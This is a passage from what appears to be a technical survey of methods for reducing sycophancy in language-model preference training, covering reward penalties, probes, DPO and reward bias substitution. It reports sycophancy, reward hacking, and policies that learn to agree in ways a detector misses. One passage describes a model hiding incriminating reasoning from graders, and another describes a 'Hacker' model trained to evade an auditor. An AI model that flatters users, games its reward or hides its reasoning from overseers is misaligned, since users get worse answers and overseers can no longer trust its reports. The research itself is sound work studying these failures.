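Gupta and colleagues included correct suggestions in both training and testing, hoping that the models would follow wrong suggestions less while still accepting most correct ones. Instead, for most combinations of model and method, correct suggestions lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. The easiest way for a model to satisfy any consistency objective is to ignore the user. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the known answers to choose better targets for output consistency, but this mainly weakened the training's effect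 on correct and wrong suggestions alike. Fein and colleagues met a similar difficulty inside reward models, where a linear edit against agreement removed good agreement along with the bad.

Their models were small and had to answer with a single letter, which may exaggerate the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the tradeoff between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. A model that can reason first can use even an uninformative challenge as a prompt to check its work.

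Still, newer models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions where the prompt contradicted the model's first answer. The contradiction was correct half the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the same answer came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. A test using only the user's suggestions would therefore favor Opus 5 without showing that it also rejected most of the information it had good reason to accept. Instructions not to be sycophantic made models less likely to adopt answers from both users and reliable sources. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff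 across 23 models that were shown answers from other models.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy comes less from seeking approval than from a failure in how models ordinarily use new information. When they told models that only a private grader would see the answer, the user's wrong belief still influenced the answer about as much. But a model could learn a habit by pleasing raters and keep it when only a grader will see the answer, so this result doesn't rule out preference training as a cause.

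If the two behaviors are closely linked, training data should include examples of both. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using DPO on four open-weight models and four datasets. One set of training pairs taught a model to keep a correct answer when the user merely objected, and another taught it to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence.

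On a fact-checking dataset, training on the first set made Llama-3.1-8B give in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but the model also corrected itself in response to evidence 54 points less often. Training on both sets made it give in 26 points less often and left its use of evidence about the same. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the first set alone made Llama more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence.

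Combined training improved both behaviors in 9 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. It worked worst on Qwen3-8B, which had given in to pressure only 17% of the time before training. Training that model only to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues' result for Qwen resembles the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another fairly resistant model, which DPO made worse.

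Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers is another way to use balanced data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to questions and made the claims right half the time. Such a claim carries no information when a question has two options, though it would with four, since a random guess would then be right only a quarter of the time. They rewarded the model for correct answers and added extra penalties for following a false claim or rejecting a true one.

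On test subjects that the training hadn't covered, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The validation results help to explain the gain:

| Claim about what most people choose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| Correct | 71.3% | 78.3% |
| Wrong | 63.3% | 68.7% |

The model did better with both correct and wrong claims, so it didn't become more resistant to wrong claims by rejecting correct ones. But it also answered much better when there was no claim. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong claims was 8 points before training and almost 10 after, so the claims had about as much influence as before. For irrelevant distracting text, which the training didn't include, the same gap fell from 33 points to 8. There the model seems to have learned to rely less on the cue and to answer more accurately.

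## Penalizing agreement in the reward

Instead of relying on training examples to discourage sycophancy, a developer can subtract points for it while the policy trains:

```
corrected reward = r(y) − α × S(y)
```

S(y) is a detector's score for how much an answer agrees with the user. The detector has to determine whether the answer endorses the user's belief and whether that belief is false.

The second judgment matters a great deal. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the user suggests the right one half the time. The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus 2 points for agreeing with the user, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy π* is correct.

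| Penalty | β | User wrong | User right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| None | 4 | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| 1 point for any agreement | 1 | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| 2 points for any agreement | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 3 points for any agreement | 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 points for agreeing with a false belief | 1 | 73% | 95% | 84% |

Raising β makes the policy more accurate when the user is wrong but less accurate on average. Penalizing all agreement works better, up to the point where the penalty cancels the reward's bonus for agreement. A larger penalty makes the policy start contradicting users who are right. The best result requires a detector for false beliefs.

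### A probe inside the reward model

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights, to detect sycophantic answers using the reward model's internal activations. The probe's raw output, S, is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for the rest.

The probe was trained on about 400 labeled examples from four sources: opinion questions about language research, movie reviews whose sentiment the user had described, open-ended questions, and comments on poems. The opinion questions alone would have taught the probe to penalize any agreement. The movie reviews were added to prevent this, and answers about them were labeled sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

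The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly, but this figure probably overstates how well it recognized bad agreement. A probe that detected any agreement would fail mainly on answers that agree with a correct user, and those appear only among the movie reviews, which make up about a quarter of the data. Simple classifiers did much worse when Fein and colleagues tested this distinction directly in other reward models.

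To choose α, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 comments on each poem in a set and measured how much the reward and the probe score varied. They set α so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward, which gave the original reward more influence.

They tested the correction on feedback sycophancy. OpenChat-3.5, an open-weight model, commented on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they really liked it, and once after they said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The measure was the positivity gap:

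```
gap = how often "I like it" made the comment more positive
    − how often "I dislike it" made the comment more positive
```

A model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap near zero, and one that always follows it has a gap of 100 points. Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 trained with RLHF, scored 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

They then used best-of-N with up to 32 candidates. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, the gap on 300 poems widened as N grew. The corrected reward narrowed it to below OpenChat's starting level. Decreasing N under UltraRM, which corresponds to raising β, could only have moved the gap back toward that level.

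With the smaller Starling-RM, trained only on synthetic preferences, the gap narrowed as N grew even with the original reward, and the correction narrowed it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the synthetic data may have contained less human bias, or that the model may have been too small to learn to favor sycophancy.

The study didn't measure whether the selected comments were still useful. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the non-sycophantic comment was more neutral than the sycophantic one, so the corrected reward might favor bland comments on poems that deserve praise. The optimization was also mild, since best-of-32 moves the policy at most about 2.5 nats from the reference. Selecting among existing answers also can't teach a model to evade the probe.

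### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues work out how large α should be if the goal is only to keep preference training from making the policy more sycophantic than its reference. Many policies meet that condition, including the reference policy itself. To preserve as much as possible of what training would otherwise have achieved, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum π*.

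Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose each response either agrees (S = 1) or doesn't (S = 0). Let M_agree be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and M_correct the same average over its corrections. Under π*,

```
odds of agreeing = reference odds × M_agree / M_correct
```

Subtracting α from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies these odds by exp(−α/β). To return them to the reference odds, the two factors must cancel, which gives

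```
α = β × ln(M_agree / M_correct)
```

If the result is negative, training already reduces agreement on that prompt and the right penalty is zero.

No other policy is closer because the divergence from π* is the sum of two parts. One comes from how often the policy agrees, and the other from how it distributes probability among agreeing responses and among corrections. The penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor relative to every correction, so the second part is zero for the penalized policy. The first part is smallest when the agreement rate is as close to that of π* as the condition allows, which is the reference rate.

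In the earlier worked example, where correctness and agreement are independent and each earns 1 point, the corrected policy is 0.12 nats from the uncorrected optimum at β = 1. The reference policy is twice as far away, at 0.24 nats, because it also loses the gain in correctness. But like any targeted correction, this one leaves the reward's other biases in place.

If agreement adds a fixed bonus to the reward, and rewards are otherwise distributed the same way whether or not a response agrees, the required α equals that bonus at every β. In other cases, α depends on β. In the earlier example with a few outstanding corrections, the required α is 0.53 at β = 4 but zero at β = 1, because strong optimization already favors those corrections. A developer who changes the KL penalty may therefore have to recalculate the agreement penalty.

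Calculating a separate α for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single α that keeps agreement from rising on average across all prompts with false beliefs. Agreement can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose agreeing earns 2 points more than correcting on one prompt and 1 point less on another, and the reference policy agrees half the time on both. At β = 1, training without a penalty raises agreement to 88% on the first prompt and lowers it to 27% on the second. A shared α of 0.5 brings the average back to 50%, but the policy still agrees 82% of the time on the first prompt and 18% on the second. Separate penalties would give 50% and 27%.

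Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction in training. They cite the probe experiment as support for a shared penalty, but that experiment used an α based on the spread of scores, not on their formula, and selected answers without training a policy. The experiment therefore supports penalizing agreement in general more than the specific amount their formula gives.

### How often the reward favors agreement

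They did measure how often such a penalty would be needed. They took questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses.

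Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, corrections already had the higher average reward, so a penalty there would do more than prevent an increase in agreement.

These shares are approximate. The instructions to support the user may also have produced more encouraging or confident writing, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contained no false belief, such as a question about the model's favorite color that suggested blue.

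The measurement nevertheless predicted how optimization would affect sycophancy. They divided the prompts by which kind of response had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different model's answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is partly expected because the same reward model divided the prompts and picked the answers. But best-of-N depends on the top-ranked answers, and the averages might not have predicted how sycophantic those would be.

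Developers may also be able to predict the gap in average reward between agreeing responses and corrections from preference data, before training a reward model. For every pairing of an agreeing response with a correction, they would calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the reward gap. One kind of response can have the higher average reward even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% lose 99% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 points lower than that of corrections.

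Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. An independent rater may enjoy a supportive tone but is less likely to share the prompt writer's misconception. They didn't test this conjecture, though it is relevant to the feedback companies collect from their users.

### Splitting the reward into five terms

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used a new reward to train policies against sycophancy. They distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, because a policy can stop giving in by becoming stubborn.

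They built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. A user then asserts one of the answers with increasing authority, for example as a student, then an economist, then a Nobel laureate. The user's opinion therefore matches the evidence in half the prompts and contradicts it in the rest.

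The reward compares each response with the model's own answer to the same question and evidence when no user pressed for an opinion, called the baseline below. A small language model estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another, and these estimates feed five terms:

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rises when the response doesn't contradict the baseline |
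| Context fidelity | Rises when the baseline entails the response |
| Position consistency | When the evidence opposes the user, adds entailment by the baseline and subtracts contradiction |
| Agreement penalty | Falls when the response hedges or follows from the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | In mathematics and physics, gives entailment by the baseline extra weight |

The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so the other terms have to offset it. The baseline is only the model's own answer, so a mistake the model makes without pressure earns a high reward, as with consistency training.

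They first fine-tuned each model on the baseline answers and then trained it with GRPO at a KL weight of 0.2. The table gives results on SycophancyEval, whose prompts differ from the training prompts. The feedback gap measures how much more positive a model is about work the user favors.

| Model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Gives in to "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.5 → −1.8 |
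| Llama-3 8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 |

Every model followed wrong suggestions less often, by about 16 percentage points, but still did so more than half the time. The other changes were small but mostly improvements. On a separate benchmark of social sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues report that the models got better at avoiding excessive validation and indirectness, but not at challenging a user's framing or moral judgment.

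To check that each term had its own intended effect, they removed the terms one at a time. Without the agreement penalty, their measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures hardly changed. Without pressure resistance, the drift between answers under weak and strong pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. These results are less informative than they look, because each measure closely resembles one of the reward terms and uses the same entailment model. Removing a term should worsen the corresponding measure even if the policy has merely learned to score well on that model.

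The paper also defines two of its measures inconsistently. The main text defines one as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative, but reports a value of −0.78 for it after the fine-tuning stage. The appendix defines that measure differently. The appendix also describes high values of another measure as bad, while the main text describes them as good. The SycophancyEval results don't depend on these definitions, so they deserve more weight.

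The KL penalty seems to have been necessary here. Mohsin and colleagues report that penalty weights below 0.2 made the policy collapse and its KL divergence jump to 0.74. Elsewhere they attribute a collapse with the same divergence to the lack of a minimum answer length. The policy had learned to write short, evasive answers that all earned about the same reward, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. To prevent this, they gave no reward to answers under 60 words.

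They don't report a sweep of KL weights with the minimum length in place, so we can't tell how much each change helped. But a tight KL penalty and a corrected reward can clearly work together. The KL weight of 0.2 was twice the largest in the sweep by Liu and colleagues, and sycophancy still dropped by a large amount. The experiment didn't include a policy trained at that weight on an uncorrected preference reward, and it measured sycophancy but not general helpfulness.

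### Hiding agreement from the reward model

A penalty leaves the original reward model unchanged. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIR, a method that instead trains the reward model so that its internal activations contain little information about the unwanted feature.

DIR uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. Unlike the correlation that ODIN removes, it is zero only when the two are independent. The loss is

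```
ranking loss + λ × estimated information about the feature
```

To estimate the information, a small network takes the difference between the reward model's activations for two answers and predicts which answer has the feature. The estimate is high when the network assigns more probability to the true label than to labels taken from other pairs. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions and changing the reward model to make the feature harder to predict.

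For sycophancy, they used much the same test as Wang and colleagues, adding "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a preference dataset. The table gives results for training data in which 40% of pairs had the phrase. The last two columns show accuracy when the phrase appears in the worse answer.

| How often the phrase marked the better answer in training | Ordinary, overall | DIR, overall | Ordinary, phrase in worse answer | DIR, phrase in worse answer |
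|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.4% | 90.9% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| 70% | 83.6% | 88.0% | 82.6% | 88.6% |

DIR raised overall accuracy by 4.4 points in the last row, where the phrase was more common in better answers. It also raised accuracy by 2.6 points in the middle row, where the phrase was equally common in better and worse answers, so an ordinary reward model should not have learned to favor it. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from something other than removing the bias, perhaps from the extra loss reducing overfitting.

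When Li and colleagues corrected for length at the same time, overall accuracy in the last row fell from 88.0% to 85.6%, still above the ordinary model's 83.6%. They also trained policies with the length correction alone, and the one that started from Llama-3.1 8B won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard and wrote shorter answers (679 tokens against 754).

The sycophancy results measure reward-model accuracy, so they don't show what a policy would learn. The sycophancy feature was also a fixed phrase with a known label. Hiding all agreement from a reward model would be risky, because the model can't judge whether an answer is right without information about what the answer endorses.

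### How OpenAI changed its rewards

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began with a change to the reward. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

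OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

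A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives 0.5 points more for correcting a false belief than for agreeing with it, and user ratings give 1 point more for agreeing. With all the weight on the main signal, training makes the policy less sycophantic. With 60% on the main signal and 40% on ratings, the combined reward is 0.1 points higher for agreeing, so sycophancy rises. A higher β would make the rise smaller, but reversing it requires changing the reward. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss the KL penalty.

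The episode also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts, since users who give a thumbs-up are doing exactly that. The evidence is weak, because several things changed at once.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". After the release, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and then restored the earlier model.

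For its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored how sycophantic responses were in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, average sycophancy fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

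These are large reductions in a widely used product, and the trials are the only evidence here from real users. But the results don't isolate the effect of the new signal, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The card's discussion of sycophancy doesn't include the scorer's design, the weight of its score or the KL setting. If the same scorer also graded the fixed test, some of the improvement on that test could come from answers that suit the scorer.

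OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. It also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of how the model handles emotional reliance by users under 18, which is a related concern but not a measure of sycophancy.

### When the policy gets past the detector

Any penalty based on a detector rewards the policy for agreeing in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs, and that an answer can support a belief by mentioning some things and not others. Such soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

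Suppose the reference policy corrects a false belief 50% of the time, endorses it openly 40% of the time and implicitly 10% of the time. Both kinds of endorsement earn 1 extra point, but the detector catches only the open kind. The table shows what happens with no penalty and with a penalty large enough to eliminate open endorsements.

| Penalty | β | Open endorsement | Implied endorsement | Total |
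|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 58% | 15% | 73% |
| None | 4 | 45% | 11% | 56% |
| Large | 1 | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Large | 4 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

At β = 1, the penalty halves total sycophancy, but implied endorsements, which the penalty's detector misses, become more than three times as common as in the reference policy. A developer who measured success with the same detector would conclude that sycophancy had disappeared. Also raising β to 4 limits the growth of implied endorsements, which is a good reason to combine the remedies despite the usual drawback of a higher β.

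Real policies can also produce answers that their reference would almost never give. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, encountered short, evasive answers even though their reward already penalized hedging. Linear probes may be especially easy to exploit, and Papadatos and Freedman cite evidence that probes can be brittle. None of these experiments checked a trained policy with a second, independently built detector. The tests on SycophancyEval come closest, because their prompts and scoring differ from those used in training.

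More capable models may be able to find a detector's weaknesses by reasoning about them instead of by trial and error. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tracks how often the model's written reasoning considers how its answers will be graded, and how often the model acts on this in ways that undermine the evaluation. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. This would make it harder to notice when a policy had learned what its sycophancy detector flags.

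## When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make another one worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen whenever unwanted traits are correlated, as length, confidence and agreement often are.

### How correcting one trait changes another

Suppose 40% of the reference policy's responses are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, 10% are long and confident, and 10% are short and hedged. The reward model gives a response 1 point for being long and 1 point for being confident, although neither trait makes it better.

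| Points for length | β | Long | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 73% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 0 | 4 | 46% | 56% |

At β = 1, removing the length bonus raises confidence from 61% to 73%, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The length bonus had been lowering confidence because long answers usually hedge.

If long answers were usually the confident ones, removing the bonus would lower confidence too. When the traits are normally distributed and each adds to the reward in proportion to its size, the rule is exact. Removing a bonus of a points per unit of length changes the average of any other trait by

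```
−a × Cov(length, other trait) / β
```

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. The other trait can be a second bias or quality itself.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and a KL weight of β = 0.02. They subtracted α points from the reward per 100 tokens, with α set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

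| Measure | Starting model | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence in right answers over wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
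| Right answers abandoned after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The measure below it is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But at α = 8, the policy's accuracy on open questions was 15 percentage points lower than without a penalty, and it stated slightly higher confidence. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so ordinary RLHF can't explain them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it, did not change significantly.

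The accuracy loss is clearer than the explanation for it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so the policy became overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the reward model gives confident answers higher scores and that the length penalty removed the hedging. They cite evidence that appending a higher confidence figure to an answer raises its score under other reward models. But they didn't test whether this reward model's bias toward confidence had caused the change. Hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. In that case the result would look more like overcorrection.

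The penalty was also large compared with the bias it was meant to remove. Without it, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit during training left little room for growth. At α = 4, answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, and the signs of overconfidence were borderline statistically significant. Clear damage appeared only at α = 8, which made answers much shorter than the starting model's. Even at α = 8, the four policies differed widely, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 29% to 52%.

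This result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, but other work suggests that the conditions behind it are common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers without changing their length. Of the 17 attributes they tested, the reward model gave higher scores for 10 that a stronger language model rated unfavorably, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. The excessive caution that Miao and colleagues saw under a length penalty may be another case, though they didn't measure whether the penalty had made it worse.

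### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained with it to the policy trained without it. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted trait other than the target changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
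| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction that strengthens another bias is easiest to mistake for a complete success when the policy has improved overall. The next round of correction may then have to address that other bias.

One weakness of this scheme is that it counts any change in another unwanted trait as contamination, even a decrease. If removing a length bonus also made the policy less sycophantic and raised quality, the result would be a "contaminated success" in the table, though most developers would welcome it.

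When quality falls and nothing else changes, developers can investigate by applying the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version gives better quality than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful.

A correction fitted to data could also help or harm the same reward model, depending on which answers the developer uses to fit it. In one mathematical example, extra length lowers the reward of very short answers and raises the reward of all others. If a straight line of reward against length is fitted to typical answers, it slopes up, so the correction penalizes length and quality falls. If the line is fitted to unusually short answers, it slopes down, so the correction rewards length and quality rises.

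### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by measuring how often it agrees with people or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measurement can distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

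The proof is a set of four cases that look identical on the test set. Every response has a length, a confidence and a quality, all normally distributed with a variance of 1. The learned reward is the sum of the three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three traits are independent. The cases differ only in how length correlates with the other traits among the reference policy's responses. By the rule above, with a = 1 and β = 1, each average shifts by minus the correlation:

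| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their rewards before and after the correction, and their true quality are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them must be the same too. (Confidence falls in the two middle rows. With a correlation of −0.5 it would rise, and the proof would work just as well.)

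The proof holds only if the test set differs from what the reference policy writes, as most public benchmarks do. If the answers come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

Test sets are still useful in practice despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the reward models' performance under best-of-N and 0.61 with their performance under PPO. These correlations are strong enough to help choose between reward models but too weak to confirm that a particular correction succeeded.

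Measuring the trained policy's own responses does distinguish the outcomes, almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in the policy's average behavior. A developer would train policies with and without the correction, or run best-of-N with each reward, and compare quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this from at least two reference policies. Even then, the developer has checked only those traits, and averages can miss a change that makes some answers more confident and others less so.

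### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues retested two existing length corrections to see whether this gap matters in practice. The first, a calibration by Huang and colleagues, subtracts a fitted length curve from the reward. The second is a probe edit by Fein and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and Lamparth and colleagues selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest before and after correction.

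Across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. However, best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers against those the uncorrected reward model chose.

| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected | Correlation: calibration | Correlation: probe edit | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: probe edit |
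|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After the calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers within a prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On grade-school mathematics, the calibration instead made all four favor longer answers more than they had originally. This is probably because harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, so a curve fitted across problems slopes down, and subtracting it rewards length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

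The probe edit did better on four of the five reward models, but it also produced the worst win rate in the table. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the chosen answers won only 46.2% of comparisons, even though the edit brought the within-prompt correlation close to zero. In their original tests, Fein and colleagues found that the edit changed this model's rewards by less than 10% for shorter responses but by up to 20% for long ones. A correction can therefore pass even the more relevant length test and still make the chosen answers worse.

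The calibration changed win rate by less than 2 points in every case, and the retest applied it at a single untuned strength, as Huang and colleagues had done. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both the retest and the probe paper. The experiment did not cover other traits or partial-strength corrections, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from substitution.

### Thirty works without enough evidence

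Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference training. None had measured enough to establish a success by their definition. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including the two corrections in the retest. Another 12 reported that the trained policy had improved, but didn't check a stated list of other unwanted traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the trained policy's quality.

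This gap in the evidence doesn't mean that most of these corrections failed. If a judge penalizes overconfident or evasive answers, its win rates already reflect some of the harm, so the gains that ODIN and other corrections showed at equal length are still some evidence of improvement. The danger is greatest when the judge shares the new bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo in which people were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers. None of the surveyed works measured how confident the trained policy's responses were, so a shift toward more assertive answers could easily have gone unnoticed.

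### How length and sycophancy are linked

A length penalty could make a model more sycophantic if its sycophantic replies tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues' study, using only posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than those that didn't (95% interval 109 to 140 characters).

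Endorsements may be shorter because people usually give reasons when they tell a stranger they behaved badly. If the same pattern holds among a reference policy's responses, a length penalty would favor endorsement. But when the models gave a bare verdict on who was at fault in a separate query, the verdict had no reliable link with the length of the full response. The association between endorsement and shorter responses is also observational, and the penalized policies in the GRPO experiment didn't become significantly more sycophantic, though that experiment tested whether a model abandons a factual answer, which is quite different from siding with someone in a quarrel.

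Other evidence suggests that correcting one of these biases can reduce the other. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two networks against each other. A language model called the Hacker learned to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while evading detection. A small network called the Auditor learned to tell the Hacker's answers from answers that people had preferred, using the reward model's internal activations. They then trained a new policy on

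```
corrected reward = r(y) × A^γ
```

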